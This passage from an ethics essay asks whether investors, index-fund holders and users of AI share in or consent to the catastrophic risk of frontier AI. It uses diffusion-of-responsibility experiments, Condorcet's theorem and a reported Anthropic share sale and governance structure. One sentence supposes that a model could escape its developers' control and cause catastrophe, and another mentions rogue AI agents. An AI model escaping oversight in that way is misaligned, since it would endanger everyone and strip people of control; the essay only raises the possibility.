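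Shareholders at least make a real choice with their own money, but Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) found in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* that people are more willing to cause harm for money when they share the decision with others.

In one experiment, 124 people, mostly students, chose between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy young mouse. Participants watched a video of mice dying in gas, so they knew how the mouse would die if they took the money. Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Everyone who chose the money received €10, but if even one member chose it, all eight mice died. The members decided at the same time, without knowing what the others would do.

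A significantly larger share of people took the money in groups than alone, and all the groups' mice died. People were more likely to take the money if they thought their own choice was less likely to decide the outcome. Falk and colleagues found the same effect in a second experiment, where participants could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. People who repeated the group version became more selfish, but people who decided alone did not.

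In another version of the charity experiment, group members decided one after another. Once somebody had taken the money, almost nobody who decided later chose the charity. People who buy shares when a company goes public are in a somewhat similar position, because earlier investors have already paid for much of its work.

People who take the money in a group may not have become more callous. Suppose each of the other seven members is as likely to take the money as not. The chance that all seven refuse it is 1 in 128, and the eighth member's choice matters only in that case. Taking the money therefore kills a sixteenth of a mouse on average (8 ÷ 128), compared with a whole mouse when someone decides alone. A person who thinks €10 is too little for a mouse's life could take the money in the group without changing her mind. The dispute about acts that seem to make no difference is over whether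 she would be right to do so.

But if her choice is reasonable in this way, we can't infer from it whether she approves of the result. All eight members could think it wrong to kill eight mice for €80 and still take the money. The retired teacher might likewise buy her shares while wishing that nobody else would. So ten million people could buy shares even if they all think the company should not build its product.

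The excuse that someone else would have done it is familiar from business. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses before its collapse, as saying that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

The experiments differ from a share offering in several ways. One participant was enough to kill all the mice, while a company needs many buyers. The harm was certain, whereas the company's product will very probably hurt nobody. The mice were also left over from laboratory breeding and would have died without the experiment, although participants learned this only afterwards. So the results show that dividing a decision can change what people do for small sums, but we can't infer from them how many of the company's investors would have refused if each had been deciding alone.

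### Whether investors notice the size of an effect

Even investors who think about the consequences of their investments may not think about how large those consequences are. *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which investors chose between two funds with the same past returns and financial risk. One fund also reduced carbon dioxide emissions. For some investors the reduction was half a tonne for every €1,000 invested, and for others it was five tonnes. The researchers measured how much more investors would pay in fees for the greener fund, and made real €1,000 investments for ten of them based on their choices.

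The 527 experienced private investors were willing to pay extra for the greener fund, but they did not pay significantly more to save five tonnes of carbon than to save half a tonne. They had understood the figures, and 95% could recall them exactly afterwards. In a variation where the funds differed in financial performance instead, investors responded strongly. A further 125 wealthy people who specialised in investing for social or environmental benefit were just as insensitive to the amount of carbon saved.

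Investors responded somewhat more to the size of the benefit when they saw two green funds side by side, but they paid only 28% more for ten times the benefit. When Heeb and colleagues cut both funds' savings to a tenth, investors offered almost the same amounts. The researchers think investors were paying for the good feeling of having chosen the greener option, and that this feeling was about equally strong however much the fund achieved.

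If people treat harm as they treated benefits in the experiment, an investor might react much the same to a 1% chance of catastrophe as to a one-in-a-million chance, although the first is 10,000 times as likely. That is a guess, because the experiment tested benefits and put no one's life at risk. The article describes an investment game by Jacquelyn Humphrey and colleagues in which people put less money into options that hurt charities but no more into options that helped them. Investors may pay more attention to harm than to good, but this doesn't show that they notice how much harm there is.

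In two other experiments, investors did pay more for larger benefits. The benefits were donations to charity, which participants could compare directly with what they were paying. The insensitivity may therefore depend on how companies present the information. A company could tell the teacher in its prospectus that her few hundred dollars add 0.0008 expected deaths, an average loss to other people of $8,000 if each life is valued at $10 million. She might think harder about that than about a general warning of catastrophe.

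### Whether large numbers correct mistakes

The opposing view is that large groups can be wiser than their members. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument in 1785. If people vote on a question with two possible answers, each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. If each voter has a 51% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 10,001 is right about 98% of the time. On this view, ten million investors together could judge the company's product much better than any one of them, even if each gave it little thought.

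The mathematics is sound, but it also works in reverse. If each person has only a 49% chance of being right, the majority of 10,001 is right about 2% of the time. Extra voters also help much less if they all make the same mistake. In *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025) found that the median private investor expected a €10,000 green investment to offset 10% of an average person's carbon footprint. The median academic expert said 2%, and the experts' most common answer was zero. Asking another million private investors would probably produce a similar overestimate, because most seem to err in the same direction.

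Researchers can design a survey to limit the pressure on experts to conform. The Delphi study on AI risks did this by using anonymous rounds, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Investors, by contrast, buy shares after reading the same prospectus and much the same news, and a rising price can persuade people to buy simply because others have bought.

Condorcet's argument also requires everyone to answer the same question. The experts were estimating the chance of a catastrophe, while investors mainly ask whether the shares will make money. Someone who thinks the product is too dangerous may still expect it to be profitable. Ten million purchases are therefore poor evidence that the risk is acceptable, even though they might be good evidence that the company will make money.

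Larger groups would not have helped in the mouse experiment. Members already knew that taking the money would kill the mice, so extra people would have had no mistake about the consequences to correct. Their presence would only have made each member less likely to be decisive, and so more willing to take the money.

A list of shareholders also leaves out everyone who decided not to buy shares. If 100 million people considered the offer and 90 million turned it down because they thought the product too dangerous, the company would still have 10 million investors.

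## Who owns, uses and is endangered by frontier AI

A defender of pooling could reply that nearly everyone now takes part in frontier AI. Pension funds and index funds give people who have never chosen a stock a stake in AI companies. More than a billion people use AI, and the fees some of them pay help to finance the next models. If one of those models killed everyone, it would kill its makers and their shareholders too. Frontier AI would then resemble a country's road traffic, in which nearly everyone takes part and anyone may get hurt. Humanity would be imposing the risk on itself, with no outsiders who could object.

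On this view, the people who create the danger only have to be roughly the same people who bear it, and nobody has to transfer a permission to drive. Anthropic's share sale is a good test of this view because it was the largest on record and came with a warning about human extinction.

### What Anthropic sold

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each. The banks running the sale fully exercised their option to buy 147 million more. When the sale closed two days later, Anthropic (2026) put the total at 1.127 billion shares and about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, privately bought another $26 billion of shares that carry almost no votes.

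Before its IPO, Anthropic was considering reserving 15% to 20% of the shares for small investors, according to Dina (*Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*, 2026). The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 later reported that they got about 15% (*Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者*, 2026), which is roughly 169 million shares worth $14 billion.

About 1,200 institutions applied for Anthropic shares and more than half got none, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in 中财网's *Anthropic“超级IPO”* (2026). The banks strongly favoured American buyers, and most European investors received no shares. Small investors did better at the brokerage Robinhood, which said every customer who wanted shares got at least one.

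Anthropic's seven founders own about 240 million shares each, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each founder owns more of the company than the sale's small investors bought in total. Those investors bought less than 1% of the company, which was worth $1.5 trillion at the sale price. At $83 a share, one founder's holding is worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

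### What the buyers could decide

The buyers had a warning. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. In the best-known sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full, Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company are concerned that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not use appropriate safeguards. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic concedes that its own safeguards "are incomplete" and may fail.

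However, the buyers got almost no say in what the company does. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each share on sale, known as Class A, carries one vote. The founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elect a majority of the board. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's statement that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The one exception is that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

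The buyers therefore decided how many shares to buy and at what price. Nobody asked them whether Anthropic should train a more dangerous model, how much risk would be too much, or who should be able to stop the training.

Strangers may well be safer under this arrangement than if investors had full control. Shareholders who wanted quick profits might push the company to spend less on safety, and the founders and trustees can refuse. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects.

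But the more the rules insulate the managers from the investors, the harder it is to see the investors as principals. In agency law a principal controls the agent, but these investors have put money into a project that other people control. The people Anthropic's conduct affects have no control either. Delaware law lets only shareholders with large enough holdings sue over how directors balance competing interests.

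Control is similarly concentrated at Anthropic's rivals. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta's shares but has more than half the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a majority of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Elon Musk has SpaceX shares that carry extra votes. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. After its reorganisation in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation and Microsoft each owned roughly a quarter of it, and the foundation appoints the board. Millions of people own a little of Alphabet or Meta through funds, but their combined votes could not stop either company from releasing a model.

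### Who is missing

The number of people in danger is much larger than the number who own or use anything.

| Group | Approximate number | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Small investors in Anthropic's sale | At most 169 million | 2% |
| People who use AI | More than 1 billion | More than 12% |
| Children under 15 | 2 billion | 25% |
| People who do not use the internet | 2 billion | 25% |
| People an extinction would kill | 8 billion | 100% |

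The first figure would be right only if every share set aside for small investors went to a different person, so the real number must be far lower. Funds and pensions reach many more people, but even if they gave two billion people a small stake in Anthropic, six billion would still have none.

Children and people in poor countries are overrepresented among those left out. A child cannot open a brokerage account, and a child who uses a chatbot for homework has made no decision about the next chatbot. Most people in poor countries have no pension fund to buy shares for them, and many have no reliable internet connection. They are also among the people with the least influence over the American government, which could regulate these companies.

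Holdings are very unequal even where share ownership is common. About six in ten American adults own shares in some form, but the richest tenth of households hold close to nine tenths of the value. Most of the public's stake in the AI companies, which a defender might cite, belongs to a small and wealthy part of the public in a few countries.

Driving is spread much more evenly than ownership of frontier AI companies. A rich man may own ten cars, but he can drive only one at a time, so he cannot endanger strangers millions of times as much as his neighbour does. Nothing similar limits how much of a company he can own.

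### Whether a fund holder takes part

Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on 21 December. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track the index, and they may buy about $6 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). Someone with $10,000 in one of these funds would then own about $75 of Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a JPMorgan estimate of more than $12 billion, which would raise that holding to about $150.

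Suppose a hospital enrols a new nurse in a pension plan that puts her savings in such a fund. Just before Christmas she will become a part-owner of Anthropic, and she may never find out. It is hard to believe that she will authorise anything new by becoming one.

The nurse agreed to own whatever the index contained, and it came to contain Anthropic. Langtry's comparison with people who sign contracts without reading them does not quite fit her, because they could have read their contracts, whereas she could not have looked up in advance which companies Nasdaq would add years later. As Parekh points out, the funds have to buy regardless of price. So possibly nobody, from the nurse to the fund manager, judged that Anthropic's work was worth the risk.

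MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that Anthropic is joining the index within weeks of its share sale, under fast-track rules that also admitted SpaceX. If every fund holder counted as taking part, a stock exchange could give an AI company many new participants by shortening a waiting period. Strangers' claims not to be put in danger can't depend on how long an exchange makes a company wait.

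The nurse does not finance Anthropic directly. Index funds normally buy from other shareholders, so the company gets none of the $6 billion. Their demand may push up the share price, though, which would make it cheaper for Anthropic to raise money later.

If ownership measured each person's contribution, even small savers would be responsible for a surprising amount of risk. The nurse's $75 is one part in 20 billion of a $1.5 trillion company. If the company's model has a 1% chance of killing eight billion people, her share is 0.004 expected deaths, about as many as an average American driver causes in 24 years. It is much more natural to say that the people who chose to build the model are imposing the risk, and that she is not.

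She still has some responsibilities. If Anthropic's work injures people and she profits from it, she may owe something towards their compensation, and she may have a reason to ask her pension plan how it uses its votes. But profiting from a decision doesn't mean she took part in making it.

### Whether it matters that investors are in danger too

If a model killed everyone, it would also kill the people who paid for it. Someone defending the risk may think this makes it fair, because those who impose the risk also face it.

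Reciprocity in Fletcher's sense compares the risks each side imposes on the other, so a risk is not reciprocal merely because the person who imposes it also bears it. A man who smokes in bed in a hotel endangers the other guests and may be in more danger himself, but they do not endanger him, and he could not answer their complaint by pointing out that he would burn too. Similarly, an AI company's founders share the risk of extinction with a farmer in Malawi, who contributes nothing to it.

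Investors who permit the risk are also in no more danger than people who don't. A man who refuses to buy any shares has the same chance of dying as the largest shareholder. Buying shares puts only an investor's money at additional risk, and she takes that risk in the hope of a profit that the man who refused will not get.

Sharing the danger gives the people in charge a strong reason to be careful, but how much this should reassure us depends on how much risk they accept for themselves. Some people at Anthropic seem to accept a lot. Amodei puts the chance of a civilisational disaster at 10–25%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). They may believe that the danger would be greater if they left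 the work to others. Whatever their reasons, we can't infer that the danger is small from their willingness to live with it.

People also have different reasons for running the same risk. Someone with a fatal illness might sensibly accept a large chance of disaster for a chance of a cure, while a healthy parent of small children might refuse. If the ill person invests in frontier AI and the parent does not, the investor's own exposure to the risk gives the parent no reason to accept the same trade.

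### Using a model and deciding to build the next one

Users have a better claim to be taking part than fund holders do, because most chose to use AI and know that they use it. For example, a pharmacist who pays for Claude and relies on it to check which medicines are unsafe together gains from it every day, and so do her customers. It would be odd for her to complain that the model should never have existed.

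A subscriber can value the model she uses and still want Anthropic to stop there. Renewing her subscription does not give Anthropic permission to build a more capable and perhaps more dangerous successor, just as flying with an airline every summer does not give it permission to test a new engine over her house.

Her money helps pay for the successor. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic told prospective investors that it has to keep releasing new models to stay competitive, so users who switch to the newest one reward the company that builds it. She is in much the same position as the retired teacher. Paying customers may bear some responsibility, but neither their small payments nor the teacher's shares make the project permissible.

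ABC News quotes Anthropic's warning that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Someone who used a model this way would impose a grave risk on everybody, while an ordinary user, such as a pharmacist, imposes nothing comparable in return. The more a catastrophe would depend on a few malicious users, the less it resembles a danger that a billion users impose on one another. A model that escaped its developers' control might cause a catastrophe without any user's involvement.

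The defender may instead say that everyone gains, including people who have never used AI. Anthropic tells investors that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach, and a cure would help people who had never heard of the company. *Anthropic IPO* (Parry, 2026) describes how the share sale could affect employment and the cost of technology for people without brokerage accounts. But these effects could be good or bad, and people do not take part in an enterprise simply because it affects them. Nolan also quotes a warning in the prospectus that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". If that happened, many people who own no shares would be worse off even without a catastrophe.

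### How far wider ownership would help

Wider ownership would reduce some of this unfairness. If Anthropic's founders and investors gave the whole company away in equal parts to everyone on Earth, each person would get shares worth about $190 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The farmer in Malawi would have a claim on the profits, which would no longer go to a few people while everyone bore the risk.

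But $190 is very little for a 1% risk of death. At the earlier illustrative rate of $10 for a one-in-a-million risk, each person would be owed $100,000. Even if every one of them drove for a lifetime, their driving would offset a 1% risk only once.

The new owners wouldn't control the company either. Lichtenberg explains that Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, however many exist. Even if all of humanity owned the company and voted unanimously against a new model, the founders could outvote them under the present rules. To give people a say, the company would have to change who controls it as well as who profits from it. Even then, parents or governments would have to vote for two billion children, and people who voted no would still face the danger if they lost.

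Spreading shares widely could make the risk harder to control, because once millions of pensions depend partly on AI companies, a government that halts a dangerous project also shrinks its own voters' savings. In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Anthropic how it could ensure that its technology would not become an existential threat. Dina quotes Warren's view that the risks "demand greater scrutiny before they become intertwined with the public capital markets". But people with pensions also want to survive, and large pension funds can press a company to be careful in ways that scattered individuals cannot. At Anthropic, though, the funds can't win a vote, so they would have to rely on persuasion.

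### A risk statement for the public

If most of the people in danger are not shareholders, Anthropic's IPO prospectus seems to address the wrong readers. Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, makes this complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). He observes that the prospectus covers catastrophe, job losses and rogue AI agents, but treats each as a possible harm to Anthropic. He wants the company to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the harm its products could do to everyone else.

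Chakravorti and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, which records who was harmed and whether any remedy exists. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor who lost skills by relying on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material. He finds that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of human skills. A public statement would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

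Chakravorti bases the proposal partly on Anthropic's legal form. Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects, and he thinks Anthropic's reports describe its efforts rather than its results. The proposal is therefore fairly modest, since the company would be doing more thoroughly what it already has to do.

There are several objections to the register. None of Chakravorti's three examples involved Anthropic's models, so it is unclear how much of the register one company should answer for. All three are also harms that have already happened to particular people, who can describe what went wrong. An extinction would leave no one to describe it, and a company could offer only a contested guess at its probability. Publishing a detailed account of how a model might help to make a weapon could also be dangerous.

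A company also has reasons to be vague about the dangers of its own AI. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", and the November suit has since used such statements against it. Lawyers would probably review a Public Risk Statement carefully before its release. An independent body could write or audit the statement, but it would need access to the company's models and internal tests.

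Some of these difficulties are manageable. A company could publish a range for the chance of catastrophe, with its reasons and the strongest disagreements among its staff, and leave out technical details that would help an attacker. If its rivals did the same, outsiders could compare the estimates. Readers could also see whether a company told investors something different from what it told the public.

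The harder problem is that the public could not use the statement to refuse the risk. An investor who dislikes a prospectus can keep her money, but a farmer in Malawi who read a Public Risk Statement would be in exactly as much danger as before. Häggström's taxi driver does not get his passengers' consent by announcing that he is about to jump the bridge. For the statement to matter to the public, it would have to go to somebody who could refuse on their behalf, such as a regulator with the power to stop a release.
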